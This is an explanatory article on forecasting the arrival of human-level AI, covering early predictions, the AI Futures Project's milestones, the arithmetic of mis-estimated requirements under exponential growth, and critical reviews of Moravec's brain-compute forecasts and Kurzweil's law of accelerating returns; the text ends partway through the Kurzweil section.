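# Forecasting human-level AI: timelines, accelerating returns and the proposed routes to general ability

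## What a date for human-level AI depends on

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Most researchers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they disagree about what would count. Since the field began in the 1950s, people have predicted arrival dates ranging from the 1980s to the twenty-second century. Most modern forecasters extend some curve, such as the speed of computers or the length of the tasks that AI can finish, to a point where they think a machine would equal a person. If they misjudge that point, the date can be decades out even if they are right about the curve.

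### The first dates

Herbert Simon was an economist and cognitive scientist who helped write the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. In a 1957 lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Allen Newell announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected the range of problems these machines could handle to widen until it matched that of the human mind. In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that logs such predictions, marks this one as a miss, since no machine of 1985 could do arbitrary human work. Simon's evidence was a handful of early programs, with no measure of how fast their range was widening, so his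 twenty-year figure looks like a judgement.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave a later date and a different argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. The explosion argument concerns what happens after that machine exists, so it doesn't help predict when people will build it. Good thought the designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and believed that a theory of how groups of nerve cells hold memory and meaning had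 already made a start on this.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his forecast mainly on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Simon's and Good's deadlines have passed, but Vinge's range has a few years left.

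### The four parts of a forecast

A dated forecast combines a target, a rising measure, a level of that measure that the forecaster thinks is enough, and a reason to expect the right software once the measure gets there. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes all four. The target was superhuman AI, which Bostrom expected in the first third of the twenty-first century. The measure was the processing power of computers, and the level was the processing power of the human brain, for which Bostrom compared several estimates. He also discussed ways people might create the software.

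A more recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

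Faster chips don't supply the software for human-level AI, so Bostrom had to explain separately where it would come from. Kokotajlo's forecast uses uplift, which already measures working software, so he only has to assume that whatever has been improving that software will continue to improve it.

The required level is harder to settle. The group's earlier forecasts relied on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The three forecasters now give uplift the most weight, partly because they find its required level less uncertain.

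### What is supposed to arrive

The oldest target still in use is the Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The result depends on the judge's skill and the length of the conversation. The test also measures only whether a machine's conversation seems human, so a machine could pass without being able to hold a job, and one that outperformed every living scientist could fail because its answers were too good.

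The other main targets concern work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the survey term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also gives an older definition, under which HLMI means machines that match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. That is a much lower bar, so comparing HLMI dates from two surveys requires checking which wording the respondents saw.

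The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whose forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute collects, uses a more detailed definition of AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if workers later improve. Panel members forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, so their dates include the time it takes to convince them.

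The AI Futures Project uses both narrower and broader milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) concerns AI research alone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet the test in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

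The same forecaster will naturally give these milestones different years. In April 2025 Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder, and 2031 for TED-AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By November 2026, according to the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and his co-authors all thought that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, but they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They expect AI researchers to build the more general system, and the gap between the dates is their forecast of how long that will take. Both figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, looking at the same evidence, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

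The date when a machine will exist is also different from the date when it will have its effects, as Simon's case shows. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) recounts a 1960 essay by Simon about the corporation of 1985, the year by which machines were later predicted to be capable of any work. In the essay, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in moving over rough ground. This advantage was comparative, meaning that it depends on what each party does relatively well. A firm may leave a job to people even though a machine could do it, because the machine is worth more elsewhere. Langlois judged that the 1960 predictions had held up remarkably well.

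Sarma and colleagues also distinguish a capability from its deployment and its effect on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median predicted years for HLMI and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

### How the measure grows

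A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is then constant. If the quantity is $M_0$ today and the doubling time is $T$, its value after a time $t$ is

$$M(t) = M_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

An S-curve starts almost the same way, but its growth slows as it nears a ceiling, and it then levels off. The growth rate can also rise, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecasts human-level AI for 2029, describes computing power as growing at a rising rate. If the growth rate increases with the quantity itself, growth can be hyperbolic, which in theory means the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and initially double about once a year.

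| Years from the start | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 29 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 415 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | about 39,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | no finite value |

After two years the columns differ by less than the error in most measurements of technology. Forecasters therefore can't learn much about a trend's shape from its early data, and have to argue from causes. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that AI which speeds up AI research could in principle produce hyperbolic growth. They add that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before it nears infinity, which bends the curve into an S. They say it is unknown when those frictions would set in for AI research.

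Ability also need not rise at the same pace as a measure such as computing. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress if each equal step in capability needs several times more computing than the last. If capability rises in proportion to computing, it grows exponentially too.

### What a wrong level costs

Suppose the measure grows exponentially and the forecaster thinks that a level $L$ is enough. Setting $M(t)$ equal to $L$ and solving for the time gives

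$$t = T \log_2 (L/M_0)$$

Now suppose the true requirement is $k$ times higher. The arrival time becomes

$$T \log_2 (kL/M_0) = T \log_2 (L/M_0) + T \log_2 k$$

If a forecast underestimates the computing power needed by a factor of $k$, the predicted date slips by $T \log_2 k$, where $T$ is the doubling time of computing power. The delay does not depend on today's level of computing power or on how far off the original date was. An underestimate by a factor of 1,000 is just under 10 doublings, so the date slips by about 10 years if the doubling time is one year and by about 20 if it is two. An underestimate by a factor of a million only doubles these delays. People who forecast from the computing power of the brain can therefore use very rough estimates of that power, provided the growth continues.

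The same rule applies to Kokotajlo's forecast. In the group's full model, the uplift at the Automated Coder is closer to 32 than 20, which raises the excess from 19 to 31 and delays the date by three and a half months. The doubling time matters more. Kokotajlo used five months, but surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested about 3.5, which would bring the date forward by half a year.

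Forecasters make revisions of this size. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimates of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, and of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At the old doubling time, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about nine months. His median moved by more than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

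Under this rule, the delay caused by an error depends on which trends a forecaster trusts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and gains from better algorithms 3 times. Together, these make effective compute grow roughly tenfold a year, rounded down, so a thousandfold error delays the date by three years. With growth in computing per dollar alone, the delay is 17 years. The delay also shrinks if growth accelerates as in the last column of the table, where going from a level of 10 to 10,000 takes about four and a half years, compared with ten under steady yearly doubling.

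All of this fails if growth stops. Suppose a forecast of 2030 assumes a two-year doubling time, but the true requirement is a thousand times higher than assumed. With steady growth, the date moves to about 2050. If growth ends in 2040, the measure reaches only 32 times its 2030 level, which is too low by a factor of about 31. The requirement is then never met unless something lowers it. Better algorithms could do that, and if they cut it threefold a year from 2040, they would close the gap in a little over three years.

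## Moravec's forecast from the computing power of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how many instructions per second a computer would need to do the brain's work. He published the method in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised it in 1998. Both times he extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when a computer that fast would be affordable. He expected the software to follow, because researchers would then have machines powerful enough to develop it on.

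### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

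$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If all nerve tissue does the same amount of computing per unit of volume, the whole brain needs

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. A version from about 1999 uses weight instead. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, and rounded the result up to the same 100 million MIPS.

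This estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec found some support in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS of computing power, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so if his brain estimate had been ten times higher, he could have made Deep Blue's result fit by supposing an efficiency of 1/300.

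The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that it is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical, but thought the error could go either way. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved unusually dense computing, or the constraint may have left it worse than other tissue.

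Later evidence about the retina points to a higher number. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) notes that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output use roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Scaled up to the brain, that gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence, since the networks may use far more computing than necessary, and judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a retina researcher, was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit. He expected human-level AI to need less, partly because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single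 quantity.

### From the price of computing to a date

*Mind Children* used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up differently. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) noted that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, so computing per dollar doubled about every two years. A typical desk computer was a million times too slow, so it needed 20 doublings, or forty years, to reach that speed. Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach it in a little over twenty years.

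Moravec's 2010 date was for the supercomputer, though people often cite it as his original date for human-level AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for around 2010. In *After Life*, Moravec himself wrote that the largest supercomputers were too expensive for AI research, and he expected robots to be ready for humanlike intellectual abilities by about 2030. *Mind Children* opens with the belief that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", as Kirkus Reviews quoted it in 1988, which means by 2038.

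By 1998 Moravec was forecasting only when hardware for human-level AI would cost about \$1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He argued that the price had to be this low because nobody would spend \$20 million on an artificial person when millions of real ones were available.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that between the two forecasts he had switched to scaling by volume, which raised the requirement tenfold, but that data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster. The 1998 paper gave a doubling time of two years in the postwar period, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or nearly seven years at the oldest pace and just over three at the newest. The faster trend roughly offset the higher requirement, so the date for cheap hardware stayed at about 2030 or a little before.

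| Forecast made | Instructions per second needed | Machine | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | After about ten years |
| 1988–89 | 10 trillion | Supercomputer | About 2010 |
| 1988–89 | 10 trillion | Personal computer | About 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | \$1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed doubling time. In a simple model he sent to his commentators, Moravec started from a 100-MIPS workstation, which needed 20 doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. Counting from 1998, computers would reach that speed in 2018 if each doubling took a year, in 2028 if it took 18 months and in 2038 if it took two years.

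### The hardware that arrived

The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived early. In 2004, he reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about \$6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky dates the milestone to 2008 but agrees that Moravec "just about nailed" this part of the forecast.

Moravec's 1998 forecast was also roughly right about when a cheap machine would reach the required speed. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that a V100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, cost about \$10,000 and performed up to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which is the forecast speed at ten times the forecast price. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the price of that speed would fall to \$1,000 in just under six years, or around 2026.

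FLOP/s and instructions per second are different units, however. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, converted Moravec's estimate to about $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. By that conversion, the \$1,000 machine arrived around 2023. The true dates are probably somewhat later, because the V100 figure is a peak speed and the price excludes the rest of the computer. Even so, Moravec's 1990s forecast was good.

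Moravec's forecast was less accurate on memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which comes to 100 terabytes. He expected memory to keep growing in step with speed, at about one megabyte per MIPS. Graphics processors typically have tens of gigabytes, far less for their speed than that ratio implies.

The \$1,000 price was also lower than Moravec's argument required, since the machine only had to be cheaper than a person. AI Impacts calculated that hardware lasting three years could cost \$2.6 million and still be no more expensive than a worker paid \$100 an hour. In 2015 Grace estimated that enough computing to match Moravec's figure for the brain cost about \$3 an hour. Grace concluded that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started.

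### What the machines could do

Moravec gave several dates for human-level ability. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. In his 1998 replies to commentators he wrote of working "towards AI around 2020", and in the model he sent them, full AI arrives in the same year as the hardware. The difference between these dates depends on how long the software takes, for which he had no measured trend.

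Moravec's 2040 forecast can't be checked yet, but it included an intermediate stage for 2010. By then he expected robots with lizardlike minds of 5,000 MIPS that people could program for almost any simple chore, such as dusting or taking out the garbage. These robots did not appear by 2010, although the computing power was available. High-end desktop computers had already reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, so even if their speed doubled only every two years, they would have reached 5,000 MIPS by about 2004.

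Moravec wrote that it would count against his forecast if robots still lacked some human skills after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. He thought this would point to a fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. A less dramatic explanation for the absence of the lizard-level robots he had forecast is that the software took longer to develop than the hardware.

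Moravec did better on the order in which abilities would arrive. He pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This fits AI in 2026, which is much stronger at mathematics than at housework, though fluent conversation came earlier than the picture implies.

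### Whether software follows cheap hardware

Moravec based his case for the software on the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Researchers had started on machines costing millions of dollars and, as budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, moved to cheaper ones of the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Chess was the main exception to the earlier lack of growth in computing power. Computer companies lent their best machines to run chess programs, which improved throughout the period.

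The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether these examples were representative. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Faster computers would not necessarily help with those problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked why that knowledge should accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power set the pace of progress under current conditions.

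Moravec's model starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation, and full AI arrives in year 20. If the funders dismiss half the researchers and spend the savings on doubling the computing power of the rest, AI arrives in year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck. So even on his own account, the date depends on how many attempts researchers need, and, as Hanson pointed out, he had no estimate of that number.

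Other critics objected to the focus on hardware. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Włodzisław Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, said speed was only one necessary condition. He cited the Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but achieved little.

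Yudkowsky's version of the objection is more exact. The computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it. If $M(t)$ is the computing power available at time $t$, $K(t)$ is that knowledge and $L(K)$ is the power required at a given state of knowledge, then human-level AI becomes possible when

$$M(t) \geq L(K(t))$$

Moravec had good data on $M$. If his estimate is right, the brain shows that some design works at about $10^{14}$ instructions per second, but people might not know that design when they first have the hardware. They might need far more computing power to make up for not knowing it, or less if they found a better design than the brain's.

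The success of neural networks supports part of Moravec's argument. A neural network gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers to fit examples, so programmers don't have to write out every rule. Moravec saw this shift begin in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computing and data into software that people wouldn't know how to write. Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs Deep Learning Singularity*, also cited deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a field whose software had to wait for fast computers. More computing can therefore supply some of the missing algorithm, which weakens Duch's objection.

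But researchers still had to find networks and training methods that worked, and Moravec did not expect neural networks to be the answer. In 1989 he wrote that they seemed to be best at simple learning of the kind slugs do. In 1998 he still thought more specialised designs were much better for robots. His general claim about computing power was more accurate than his judgement of which programs would benefit from it.

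Training a system also takes far more computing than running it, and Moravec's dates were only for running it. He did foresee the difference, and imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every machine. For robots with humanlike minds, a factory computer would need to run at about $10^{17}$ instructions per second. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, was in that range. By Carlsmith's figures it cost about \$1 billion, 100,000 times as much as the graphics processor that matched Moravec's estimate for the brain.

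## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2029

Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a theory of why the price falls, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, and concluded that it would fall ever faster. He used the theory to forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that a "Singularity" would follow around 2045, when technology would change too fast for unaided people to keep up. He first published the 2029 date in 1999 and has kept it since, although he has changed several of the numbers behind it.

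### Feedback, paradigms and investment

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that feedback makes technology improve exponentially. People use the tools from one stage to build the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones, and better tools bring the next stage sooner. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth, meaning exponential growth at a rate that also rises exponentially.

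Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each one, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off, and engineers then move to another. He counts five so far in computing: electromechanical machines like those that processed the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, covers only the fifth.

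Critics often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as when a species fills a new habitat. Kurzweil replied that the main resource here is the stock of tools and designs, which grows as people use it. He agreed that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but calculated that people would not come near that limit this century. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* described a nearer limit. The growth projected to 2045 requires energy technologies that don't exist yet and would have to be in wide use within about a decade. Kurzweil expects cheap solar power and eventually fusion.

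Kurzweil's reply on ultimate limits is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a new paradigm will be ready when an old one levels off. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still placed the successor to transistors in the future. Computing per dollar kept improving anyway, partly through chips that do many simple calculations at once.

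Some of the trends that Kurzweil grouped under the law did stop. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes a chart of rising microprocessor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Chips then ran at a few billion cycles per second, and Kurzweil expected molecular circuits to reach trillions. His 2024 book still gives the speed of digital technology as several billion. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objected that he had picked technologies that fit the law, but even among those, clock speed soon stopped fitting. Kurzweil would presumably answer that cost is the better measure because it captures every kind of improvement. That defends his forecast for computing but weakens the claim that the law holds for technology in general.

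### Accelerating history

The law is also supposed to cover evolution and the whole history of technology. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can reproduce the figure by letting each decade run throughout at the speed it reaches at its end:

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024) = 20{,}460$$

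If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, assumed that this pattern would continue and argued that such growth is unsustainable in practice. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's rule is milder, because a rate that doubles every decade makes successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time grows without limit. More basically, nobody has a way to measure a year of progress, so neither figure can be tested.

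As evidence, Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis showed how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis showed the time until the next one. Both scales were logarithmic, so each step multiplied the time by ten. The points fell close to a straight line. To answer the objection that he had chosen the events himself, he plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis had merged such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which also showed the trend.

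Combining lists removes one person's quirks but leaves any bias that the compilers share. All of them looked back from about the same date, and people remember the recent past in more detail. The chart is very sensitive to this. On Kurzweil's plot, two billion years separate the origin of life, roughly four billion years ago, from the first cells of the next major type. Fourteen years separate the personal computer, about thirty years before the book, from the Web. Each gap is about half the event's age. If $a$ is the age of an event and $\Delta$ the time to the next, the pattern is roughly

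$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

Under this rule, events become infinitely frequent as $a$ approaches zero, the moment someone draws the chart. A historian in 1900 who listed events in the same proportions would have found the same line, ending in 1900. Some of the acceleration is certainly real, since life on Earth took nearly three billion years to become multicellular. But the chart can't give a growth rate for the next few decades.

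Unlike Kurzweil, Modis read his milestones as part of an S-curve, with the pace of change now near its peak and due to slow down. Kurzweil generally answers arguments from S-curves by saying that each curve describes a single paradigm, while the series of paradigms continues. The milestones can't settle this, partly because people won't decide which recent events were milestones until long afterwards. Computing gives a better test because its speed and price can be measured in units.

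### The forty-nine machines

Kurzweil collected 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted the instructions per second that \$1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2000.

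In remarks recorded by the Computer History Museum (2009), Kurzweil described a smooth progression over 110 years, with no visible effect from the Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. A fair amount of this smoothness comes from the scale of the chart. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of his 2024 book by a programmer who had spent a career making code run faster, notes that the line in the later version of the plot is flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up. A forecast based on the 1978 machine would have been wrong by years, but that error almost disappears on a chart covering 80 years.

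The choice of machines also affects the slope of the trend, which a few unusual machines at either end can change. A list of famous computers favours those that were advanced for their time, and the 2024 chart explicitly uses only the best price-performance achieved. This is sensible for forecasting what the best machines will do, but it shows less about what a typical buyer could get.

### The growth model

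Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. $V$ is the speed of computing that a fixed sum buys. $W$ is what he calls world knowledge, which here means only knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to this knowledge, and that computers add to it in proportion to their speed:

$$V = C_1 W, \qquad W = W_0 + C_2\int_0^t V\,dt$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The starting knowledge $W_0$ is missing from the essay's version, but without it nothing would ever grow. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

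$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C_1 C_2 W, \qquad W = W_0\,e^{C_1 C_2 t}$$

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of $\ln 2/(C_1C_2)$. The 49 machines had shown doubling times that shrank, so Kurzweil added spending on computing, $N$, which grows at its own exponential rate $g$. Setting $N = e^{gt}$, knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by speed:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 N V = C_1 C_2\,e^{gt}\,W$$

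Dividing by $W$ shows that the growth rate is $C_1C_2e^{gt}$, which itself grows exponentially. Integrating from 0 to $t$ gives

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{C_1C_2}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right]$$

This is a double exponential, and $V$ follows the same curve.

The 2001 essay has a different solution, in which a constant raised to a multiple of $t$ is raised again to a multiple of $t$. Multiplying the exponents turns this into a constant raised to $t^2$. Its growth rate rises in a straight line, so it eventually falls far behind a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, has the correct form. The mistake doesn't affect his dates, because he took those from a separate formula fitted to the data:

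$$\text{calculations per second per } \$1{,}000 = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

For 2000, 3.4 is raised to the power 1, so the exponent is $6 \times 3.4 - 11 = 9.4$. For 2023, it is $6 \times 3.4^{1.23} - 11$, or about 16.03. The table also gives the doubling time the formula implies for each year.

| Year | Calculations per second for \$1,000 | Doubling time |
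|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | 14 months |
| 2023 | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 11 months |
| 2049 | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 8 months |

The twentieth-century data barely distinguish this curve from the mistaken one. If the starting date can vary, a $t^2$ curve can pass exactly through the formula's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000. It then gives one-eighth as much computing as the formula in 2023, and less than 1/800 as much in 2045.

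The assumed link between knowledge and speed matters even more. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* uses the same two variables but assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that $V = e^W$. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers do all the work and $dW/dt = V$, the solution is $V = -1/t$, where $t$ is negative and rises towards zero, and speed becomes infinite at $t = 0$.

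Kurzweil agreed that innovations usually multiply one another's effects, and called his own assumption conservative for that reason. He still rejected an infinite result, because matter and energy appear to be finite and because a double exponential matched the data. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also reaches a double exponential without growth in spending, by adding a term for the value of networks: $dW/dt = W + W\ln W$. The model can therefore yield steady growth, accelerating growth or a blow-up at a finite date, depending on an assumption that Kurzweil chose partly to fit the curve he already had.

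The fit also conflicts with Kurzweil's explanation for it. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, which corresponds to a $g$ of only about 1.2% a year. Yet he describes the computer industry growing from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than \$1 trillion in annual revenue by 2005. If knowledge had responded to spending as the model assumes, the growth rate would have risen by a factor of thousands, but in his own data it roughly tripled over most of the century. The extra spending raised the growth rate much less than the model implies, as one would expect if research gets less productive as a field advances.

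### From the brain to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

Kurzweil's estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain is 200 times Moravec's. Kurzweil counted activity in every connection between neurons, while Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job. Kurzweil called his figure conservatively high and noted that simulations of the brain's hearing system used about a thousandth of the computing that a count of its neurons would suggest.

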